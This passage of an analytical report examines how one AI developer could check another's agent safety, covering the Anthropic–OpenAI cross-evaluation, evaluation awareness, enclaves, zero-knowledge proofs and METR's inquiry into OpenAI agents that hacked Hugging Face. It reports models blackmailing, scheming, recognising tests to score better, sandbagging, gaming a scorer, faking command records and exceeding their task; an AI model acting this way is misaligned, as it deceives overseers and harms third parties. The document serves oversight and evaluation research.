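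A host that substitutes another model only some of the time is much harder to catch. If it sends one request in ten to the other model, the difference between the two sets of probabilities shrinks to a tenth, and *D*, which depends on the square of that difference, shrinks to a hundredth. The tester then needs roughly 100 times as many answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests that use only text do poorly against subtle or occasional substitution. Tests do better when the service also reveals the probabilities behind each word, but many services don't.

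If B keeps its weights private, A has no trusted copy, but it can save the answers it got during testing and compare them with answers to the same prompts a month later. A could infer from a large *D* that something had changed and that its test results might be out of date, but not whether the system had become less safe, since a compressed model may be just as safe as the original.

Even an honest host can disturb a test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security had to restrict its DeepSeek runs to one provider after earlier runs through a different provider involved "heavy fallback", meaning requests often went somewhere other than the intended route.

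### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal tests of misaligned behaviour on the other's public models, and on 27 August both published their findings. A could propose a similar exchange to B. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. Each company used the other's public programming interface, with some of the outer filters relaxed so they would not block the test questions.

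Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It did most of the testing with an auditing agent built on a version of Opus 4 that it had trained to help with any request. The agent started from 250 written instructions, played the user and invented the surroundings, such as a company's files or a control system. Anthropic averaged the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Opus 4 also scored the conversations, without being told which model it was reading, though in rare cases a model named itself.

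Bowman and colleagues found no "egregiously misaligned" model from either company, though every model did something concerning in at least one simulated setting. They judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as their own best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harm. When a system prompt encouraged it, they gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs or planning attacks, often after one direct request. All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The worst cases, in which a model encouraged a user's apparent delusions, were especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.

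Every model also occasionally leaked evidence of wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and Opus 4 did so slightly more than the rest. In a scenario Anthropic adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

OpenAI ran different tests and found that Claude models were strong at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. They were as good as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better, at keeping a hidden password secret. On factual questions without web access, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, or covertly pursuing some other aim.

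Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap on one test reflected grading errors. In that test, OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model, disguising each question in about 20 ways, and an automated grader judged the answers. Its staff read a large sample of the apparent failures and found that the grader often marked polite redirections as compliance, and that Claude models redirected more often. They also noticed that Claude sometimes resisted requests translated into rarely used languages only because it had not understood them.

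Neither company claimed a precise comparison, and the reports give good reasons why. Anthropic could not run any test that required a model's private reasoning text. It also had more access to its own models, and more experience with them, than it had with OpenAI's. It left out o3-pro, a stronger OpenAI model, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with the interface that model needed. Those tools also used a plain-text format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with that format in about 6% of all transcripts.

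Anthropic switched off Claude's extended reasoning for the auditing conversations, while OpenAI usually left it on in its tests. This matters because OpenAI found that Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning than without.

A and B could learn from such an exchange which kinds of failure to look for. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating their hand-built scenarios as proof that a model sometimes behaves in a certain way, not as a measure of how often it does. They call the absolute scores from their auditing agent meaningless because the scores depend so heavily on which behaviours the agent looked for, although clear differences between models usually reflect something real. Using Claude as both auditor and judge is another weakness, because Kim and colleagues' work suggests that a model overlooks mistakes it also makes, even when the models' names are hidden.

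Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of their safety testing because the exchanges take so much organising. They see more promise in releasing test materials for anyone to use. Relations between the companies were also strained. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service.

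### Comparing results from different testers

Two assessors can test the same model and rank it differently. In December 2024 the British institute and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a joint test in which each ran its own suite. On the American suite, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On the British suite, o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges, while the best comparison model solved 46%.

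Chance may explain part of the reversal. On the American suite, o1 solved 18 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 also solved all 14 of those, so the two models' results differ on only four challenges. If the models were equally good, one of them would win all four about one time in eight. The suites also differed in content, as all the American challenges were public while 32 of the 47 British ones were private. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools, and they had to adjust their agents to help it recover from errors.

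The wider international network of government institutes also found that small differences in method affected the results in its 2024 pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In 2025 it tested models in several languages and as agents.

The two institutes shared more of the work when they tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark, though CAISI had scored it at 21.4% two weeks earlier. This 2.6-point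 difference is about a third of the eight-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

The private testing firm A Security reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in the firm's test applications, more than any of the five Google, xAI and OpenAI models in the comparison. This doesn't contradict the government results, because the firm tested different models and used them to run its own four-agent system. The firm also counted how often each model reported findings outside its assigned task, which is closer to a safety failure. DeepSeek's model did so on at least 4.5% of assignments, compared with under 2.5% for every other model.

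A can usefully check whether anything stays the same when the tester changes. Suppose A and B jointly run two test suites on both companies' agents and get these failure rates.

| | A's agents | B's agents | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite 1 | 2% | 6% | 3 |
| Suite 2 | 5% | 15% | 3 |

The suites give different failure rates for each company's agents, but on both, B's agents fail three times as often as A's. This would happen if each failure rate were the suite's harshness multiplied by the agents' tendency to fail. Suite 2 would then be 2.5 times as harsh as suite 1, and the harshness would cancel when A divides B's rate by its own on the same suite.

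Neither suite measures the rate in ordinary use, but A already has an estimate for its own agents of 2 in 100,000. If the ratio of three also holds in ordinary work, B's rate is about 6 in 100,000, just above A's limit of 5. Uncertainty in A's rate widens this to between about 1.6 and 15 in 100,000, which is still far narrower than the range of 0.1 to 38 that A got by assuming a moderate spread between developers. But A needs enough runs to estimate the ratio precisely. With 100 runs of each company's agents on suite 1, the ratio could be from about 0.6 to 15, while 1,000 runs would narrow this to between 1.8 and 4.9.

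The ratio cannot stay fixed when failures are common. On a suite where A's agents failed 40% of the time, B's would have to fail 120% of the time. CAISI's formula avoids this by using odds, the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. B's odds of failure are 3.1 times A's on suite 1 and 3.4 times A's on suite 2. If they were 3.2 times A's on the harsher suite, B's agents would fail 68% of the time. The two methods nearly agree when failures are rare, so this alone wouldn't change A's estimate much.

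Building a suite from one company's known failures creates a more serious problem. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions reused conversations that its staff had devised to make OpenAI's models fail, and Claude models did well on them. OpenAI acknowledged that this was to be expected, because Claude might have weaknesses nobody had searched for. If A bases both suites on its own agents' failures, B's agents will look better than they are. A and B could each write one suite instead. If the ratio came out near three on both, A would have more reason to trust it. If B looked worse only on A's suite, A should suspect that the suite was responsible for the result.

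Unfamiliar tools could also create a false ratio. If B's agents mishandle A's file formats in 6% of runs and the scoring counts each error as a failure, that alone would explain B's result on suite 1. The ratio may also differ between kinds of failure. B's agents could make three times as many harmless mistakes as A's but delete data less often, so A should calculate the ratio separately for the failures it cares about.

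### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that B's agents behave the same way in tests as in actual use. But a model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave better during the test. This threatens outside testing more than any of the earlier problems because A cannot fix it by running more tests of the same kind.

Models were already fairly good at spotting tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues had models sort transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went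 from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

Recognising a test does no harm to the result if the model then behaves as usual. The trouble comes when it doesn't. Suppose B's agents recognise a share *a* of A's tests and never misbehave in those, but fail at their normal rate *p* in the rest. A will measure:

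measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *p*

If B's agents recognise 80% of tests, A sees only a fifth of their true failure rate and needs 300,000 runs without a failure, instead of 60,000, to show that they meet its limit. If they recognise every test, no number of runs is enough. A can't correct the observed rate by dividing it by (1 − *a*), because it doesn't know *a*, the share of tests the agents recognise.

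Awareness can also distort the ratio between A and B. If A's agents recognise 10% of the tests and B's recognise 70%, A's measured failure rate falls to 90% of its true value and B's falls to 30%. B's agents could then fail three times as often as A's at work and get the same score. Both suites would probably give this same wrong result, so their agreement doesn't rule out the error.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. Refusals can also lower a score, without any deception. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. A tester who has the model's weights can also train it briefly on correct solutions. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had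 the skill all along. If the score stays low, the model may lack the skill or the training may have been inadequate.

Anthropic's exchange with OpenAI also tested whether models could finish an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one, with another model monitoring them. The models succeeded too rarely for Bowman and colleagues to be acutely worried that these models could undermine evaluations. The models tested were from early 2025, and later ones are far more capable.

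A tester can look for awareness by reading the model's reasoning for remarks like DeepSeek's. This gives a minimum estimate, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models even with OpenAI's cooperation, so A is unlikely to see B's. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all the reasoning text it produces.

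Researchers can also look inside the model if they have its weights or B's help, but not through a public interface alone. They record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it reads examples of tests and of real work. They find a pattern that separates the two, suppress it, and run the safety tests again. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more in some tests, which suggests that its awareness of being tested had been improving its scores. But the pattern may represent something similar to testing, such as fiction or an odd request, and suppressing it may disturb other behaviour or leave some awareness in place.

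Making tests more realistic needs less access, and A is well placed to do it. A has thousands of real coding jobs that its own agents have already done, and can give B's agents copies with the original files and instructions. Because the jobs were once real work, B's agents would have little evidence that they were being tested. Tests of serious harm are harder to disguise. A convenient opportunity to destroy a company's records or leak its secrets may look staged, and A cannot safely offer a real one. Agents may therefore be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most.

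The most direct check is to compare test results with what happens in use. OpenAI can do this with its estimates from some 200,000 real conversations per model. If a kind of failure is much more common in those conversations than in the company's tests, the tests are missing something. This method has too little data to measure rare harms. Even if OpenAI found no failures in 200,000 conversations, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below 1.5 in 100,000. A has no such conversations from B's other customers. It could collect some of its own only by giving B's agents real work, starting with low-stakes jobs.

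## Can data be checked without being disclosed?

B holds the conversations and logs that A lacks. B might let A learn a number from them, such as a count of failures, as long as nobody at A could read the rest. A also wants to keep its test questions from B. Secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation are ways to get a result from data without showing the data to the other side.

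### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its contents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who opens the machine and reads the memory gets only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

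Encryption keeps out the machine's owner, but A also needs to know what the software inside will do with its questions. A finds out through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software the machine is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes. A compares them with the hashes of software that it, or someone it trusts, has read and compiled, and sends its questions only if they all match. A's request includes a random number that must appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

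Two parties can share an enclave once they agree on the software. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. Each enters a bank balance, and the program outputs who has more, deletes both figures and shuts down. A and B could do the same with B's log. B would load its transcripts, and A would load a program that applies A's own definition of a serious failure, so B would no longer decide what counts as serious. The enclave would release only the number of failures and the number of runs.

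A must still trust the chip's manufacturer, which manages the keys behind the certificates and writes low-level code that outsiders cannot inspect. A must also assume that the manufacturer is not colluding with whoever runs the machine. Enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development. This is a serious weakness if the enclave is in B's own data centre.

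### The double-blind test of Gemini

In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported using an enclave to test one organisation's frontier-class model on another's private questions without either organisation seeing what the other supplied. They believe this was the first such test. The model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 AI chip and an Intel processor whose TDX feature encrypts memory.

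The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore. PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange between the evaluators and Google DeepMind. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator saw the model's weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

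Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special privilege.
3. Each party requests the signed hashes and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or the prompts to work with.
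5. Each uploads its real data and code, blacking out any code it wants to keep secret.
6. Each reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, it gets a signed assurance that they use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party they have chosen.

The Gemini test did not fully meet step 6. Google's code for running the model includes proprietary parts, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the list, and it accepted the arrangement knowing this.

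Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot build an exact copy because the build uses private signing keys. AVERI wanted to keep its prompts secret from Google, yet it relied partly on Google for assurance that they stayed secret. Nothing suggests that the prompts leaked, but a rival developer might not accept the same arrangement.

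The paper reports no scores, so it is evidence only about the procedure. Even with scores, the attestation would describe only the model inside the enclave, and A would need other evidence that B's customers get the same model.

The method needs little extra computing. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA figure of under 5%, though they report no measurement of their own. The greater demand is on people's time, as a 2024 pilot had already shown. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute rehearsed the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.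 When the secrets are real, lawyers and code reviewers have to be involved too.

Current enclaves are also impractical for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes, according to FAR.AI's summary. A model with 2 terabytes of weights would need 25 H100 chips just to hold them. Connecting many enclaves also creates new ways for information to leak, such as through the timing of messages between chips.

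### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

With a zero-knowledge proof, B can convince A that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that a model with certain fixed weights gave certain answers to a list of questions, and therefore scored 91%.

B begins by publishing a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that ties B to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the questions. B's software writes the run as a huge system of equations, in which every number follows from earlier ones, and encodes the equations as polynomials. A doesn't repeat the calculation. It checks the polynomials at a random point, where B must supply values that fit its commitment. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if A picks from *N* possible points:

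chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ *d*/*N*

The proof system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) picks many of its points from a set of about 2^124. If *d* were one million, a false claim would pass such a check less than once in 10^31 tries. In practice a hash function picks the points, so B can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, combined proofs of this kind into a certificate that a private model had reached a stated score. Their method also lets users challenge a provider to show that the model it serves is the certified one. The largest models the paper demonstrated were small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

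The test questions were public. A could keep its questions secret until B had committed to its weights, which would stop B from training that model on them. But B has to run the model on the questions, so B will see them and A can't safely reuse them. An enclave protects both the questions and the weights.

Proofs have become much faster since then. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that the company and academic partners tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the same model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, so 1,000 would take around nine seconds.

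The next table compares FlashProve with Sable, using figures from Solberg, Infobae and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The cost ratios have different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
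| Proving compared with ordinary running | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, according to Solberg. But each proof leaks some information, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

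A needs 60,000 failure-free runs to show that B's agents meet A's limit. If each run were only 1,024 tokens long, one H100 could produce proofs for all of them with FlashProve in about six and a half days. The main difficulties are that a coding agent usually processes far more than 1,024 tokens in a single run, and that a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply by default.

The proofs also describe a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Ordinary models use approximate decimal arithmetic, and tiny rounding differences can change the next word. Both systems therefore produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, for FlashProve,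 none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. Unless B serves the whole-number version to customers, a proven score is for a model that differs slightly from B's product.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to solve this by checking random parts of the ordinary run, within a tolerance for rounding. The default settings would let a provider skip just under half of the computation without being caught, though Song argues that realistic cheating, such as substituting a cheaper model, would affect more than half. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The work is very recent and comes from a single independent researcher.

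Here A has to trust the mathematics and the code, but not a chip manufacturer. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol is sound. Help Net Security notes that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

A zero-knowledge proof shows which text an agent's model produced, but whether that text deleted a customer's files depends on the tools and permissions around the model. Such proofs are therefore better suited to showing that B hasn't swapped its model than to measuring how often its agents do harm.

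### Pooling totals with multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing their figures to each other or to a central office. The simplest case is a sum. Suppose A, B and a third developer, C, had 4, 9 and 2 serious failures. Each developer splits its count into three numbers from 0 to 99. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last two digits of their sum equal the count. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the others.

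| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count (4) | 37 | 82 | 85 |
| B's count (9) | 61 | 15 | 33 |
| C's count (2) | 90 | 48 | 64 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | 88 | 45 | 82 |

Each developer announces only the bottom number in its column. These numbers add up to 215, and the last two digits, 15, are the true total. A can't learn anything about B's count from the single number it received from B, because that number is random. If the developers add up their numbers of runs in the same way, they can also calculate a combined failure rate.

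The total still reveals some information. A can subtract its own 4 failures and learn that B and C had 11 between them. If A and C share their counts with each other, they can work out B's count exactly. If A and B were the only developers in the pool, A could do this alone.

Pooling could also help A estimate how much failure rates vary between developers, which it could not learn from its own record. If each developer enters the logarithm of its rate and the square of that logarithm, the two totals are enough to calculate *σ*, the spread. With three developers, though, A could subtract its own entries and solve for the other two rates, but it could not tell which was whose. A larger pool would hide individual rates better.

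de Castro and colleagues (2020), in *SCRAM*, used encrypted computation to pool companies' losses from cyberattacks, which firms guard for much the same reasons that AI developers guard their incidents. The paper counts six companies and 49 incidents, while Security Magazine gives seven and 50. The companies were large, with 50,000 employees on average. The researchers linked the losses to failures in a standard list of nearly 200 security measures, to see which failures cost the most. The three most expensive each accounted for more than $1 million in total, according to MIT's *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*.

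AI developers could do something similar with a common list of failure types and safeguards. They would learn which safeguards fail most often across the industry without any company publishing its incidents. But only a few companies build the most powerful models, and *Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024) found that existing privacy methods are limited when the pooled dataset is small. If only one developer makes agents that trade shares, everyone will know whose trading failures are in the total.

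Adding up a few counts this way takes almost no computing. Running a whole language model is much harder, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to communication between the parties. For now, the method is better suited to adding up figures than to testing models. Participants must also trust that the others are not colluding and have entered their true figures. If one developer enters zero instead of nine, the total will be too low and the others won't be able to tell why.

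### Failures that never reached the log

All three methods are limited by the data B supplies. An enclave can count the failures in B's log perfectly and still give A the wrong number if B deleted some entries or its monitoring missed some failures. B could publish a hash of its log every day, which would expose later deletions but not events that B never recorded.

To look for omissions, A needs a list of events from a source that doesn't depend on B's log. B should publish the hash of its log first, so that it can't add entries after seeing the list. A then picks *n* events from the list at random and looks for each in the log. They could do the matching inside an enclave, so that neither reads the other's records. If a share *m* of the events is missing from the log:

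chance of finding at least one omission = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If 1% of events are missing, the chance that a check of 300 finds at least one missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. So if A finds all 300 in the log, it can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the events on its list are missing. This is the same rule of three used earlier for failures, applied here to omissions.

The check can also estimate *d*, the share of failures that B's monitoring catches. If 270 of 300 independently known failures are in the log, *d* is probably about 90%. If B recorded 18 failures in 20,000 runs, A can then estimate that there were about 20 actual failures, or 1 in 1,000 runs.

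All this depends on A checking a sample of failures. If A samples from all of B's runs instead, it is very unlikely to find a missing one. Suppose B's agents fail twice in 100,000 runs and B deletes every failure. Then 0.002% of runs are missing, and a random sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including one. A would have to check about 150,000 runs for a 95% chance. But collecting 300 failures at that rate would take about 15 million runs, and A would have to learn of those failures from someone other than B.

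Customers, victims and outside researchers know about some of B's failures. Outside researchers, for instance, documented the OpenAI agents that had taken over a German-language wiki. But outsiders mostly notice conspicuous failures, which B's monitoring is also most likely to catch. For example, B's agents might have had 1,000 failures, with 500 obvious ones all in the log and 500 well-hidden ones all missing from it. If A's list contains 300 failures reported by customers who saw only obvious ones, A will find all 300 in the log and conclude that the log is nearly complete, even though half the failures are missing.

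Failures inside B's own offices leave even fewer traces outside, so finding them may require an inspector who can read the raw logs. B could also run its agents only on attested software that records every request before the model receives it. A would then need to know that B was not running the same agents on other machines. Sensors that measure a data centre's power use could reveal computing that the log does not account for, and rival states might also use them to monitor each other. FAR.AI's summary describes the readings from such sensors as noisy and coarse, and A could not use them to identify which runs had failed.

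A can create a small independent source of data itself. It could leave decoy passwords in files that B's agents have no permission to open, record each time an agent takes one, and check whether B's log contains the same events. A's record would not depend on B's monitoring, but it would cover only the kinds of failure A had thought to test for, and an agent that recognised the decoys might leave them alone.

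## What can outside inspectors settle from inside the company?

An inspector whom B lets into its offices can look for failures that leave no trace outside. Transcripts show what an agent did before and after it went wrong, and often the reasoning it wrote along the way. Staff can explain how they assembled a dataset and what they left out. Training records may show that B accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and the inspector can examine unreleased versions, which no customer can test. A score shows only how often an agent failed one test, but this evidence can show why it failed and whether the same cause could lead to failures elsewhere.

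An inspector can also measure *d*, the share of failures that B's monitoring catches, by staging failures rather than waiting for victims to report real ones. If the monitoring flags 90 of 100 staged failures, *d* is probably between 82% and 95%, provided the staged failures are about as hard to spot as real ones. OpenAI has already had its monitors stress-tested by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI.

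### Four levels of assurance

A can rely more on an inspection when the inspector had to take less on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
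| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of systems and internal processes, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Takes the fewest assumptions for granted | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

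An auditor working at either of the two feasible levels therefore cannot rule out that B has misled them. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, and continuous automated checks of things that change fast, such as software settings. A new release or a serious incident should also trigger a review.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

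The most detailed published inspection of this kind followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found inside OpenAI.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same store, noticed one another's traces there and began leaving messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged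 more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But from reading a paper about the test, they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by an unintended route. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI had not set it up, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

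On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it devised a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server return unrelated data, and another agent then ran its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI learned only later that its own agents were responsible.

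### What the investigators saw

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simpler rule that selected any agent that mentioned the main message board. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. From the larger set, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated much of the cheating.

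They also tested whether the set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their set covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is the check for omissions described in the previous section, and it has the same weakness, because a sample from the message board misses agents that communicated only by other means. The investigators found some communication elsewhere but judged it a small minority.

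To study motives, the investigators had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could give an agent several motives, and it labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

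Even so, the finding changed the accepted explanation. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had relayed OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The difference affects what a developer needs to fix, because locking the answers away can stop agents from stealing them but does nothing about agents trying to deceive whoever marks their work.

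In the transcripts the investigators sampled, agents often recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task but rarely refrained from it. One agent called it malicious and refused to take part. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. METR could not rule out subtler fakes. Inspectors can't treat transcripts as a neutral record if the agents they are inspecting can alter them.

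### What they could not check

One internal prototype model accounted for about 95% of the activity. The investigators could not question it or rerun it under different conditions because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the activity. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. METR did not notice Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have.

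OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed on seven questions. These did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The agreed dates excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators therefore had transcripts and interviews, but no evidence about training conditions.

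If B were OpenAI, A could learn much from this report about how such agents fail, but could not calculate a failure rate from it. The 700 attackers coordinated through one message board, so they are closer to one failure than to 700. In its own incident report, OpenAI also describes the main model as a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT set-up, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That figure is reassuring for customers, but it comes from OpenAI itself.

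### Evaluators who stay longer

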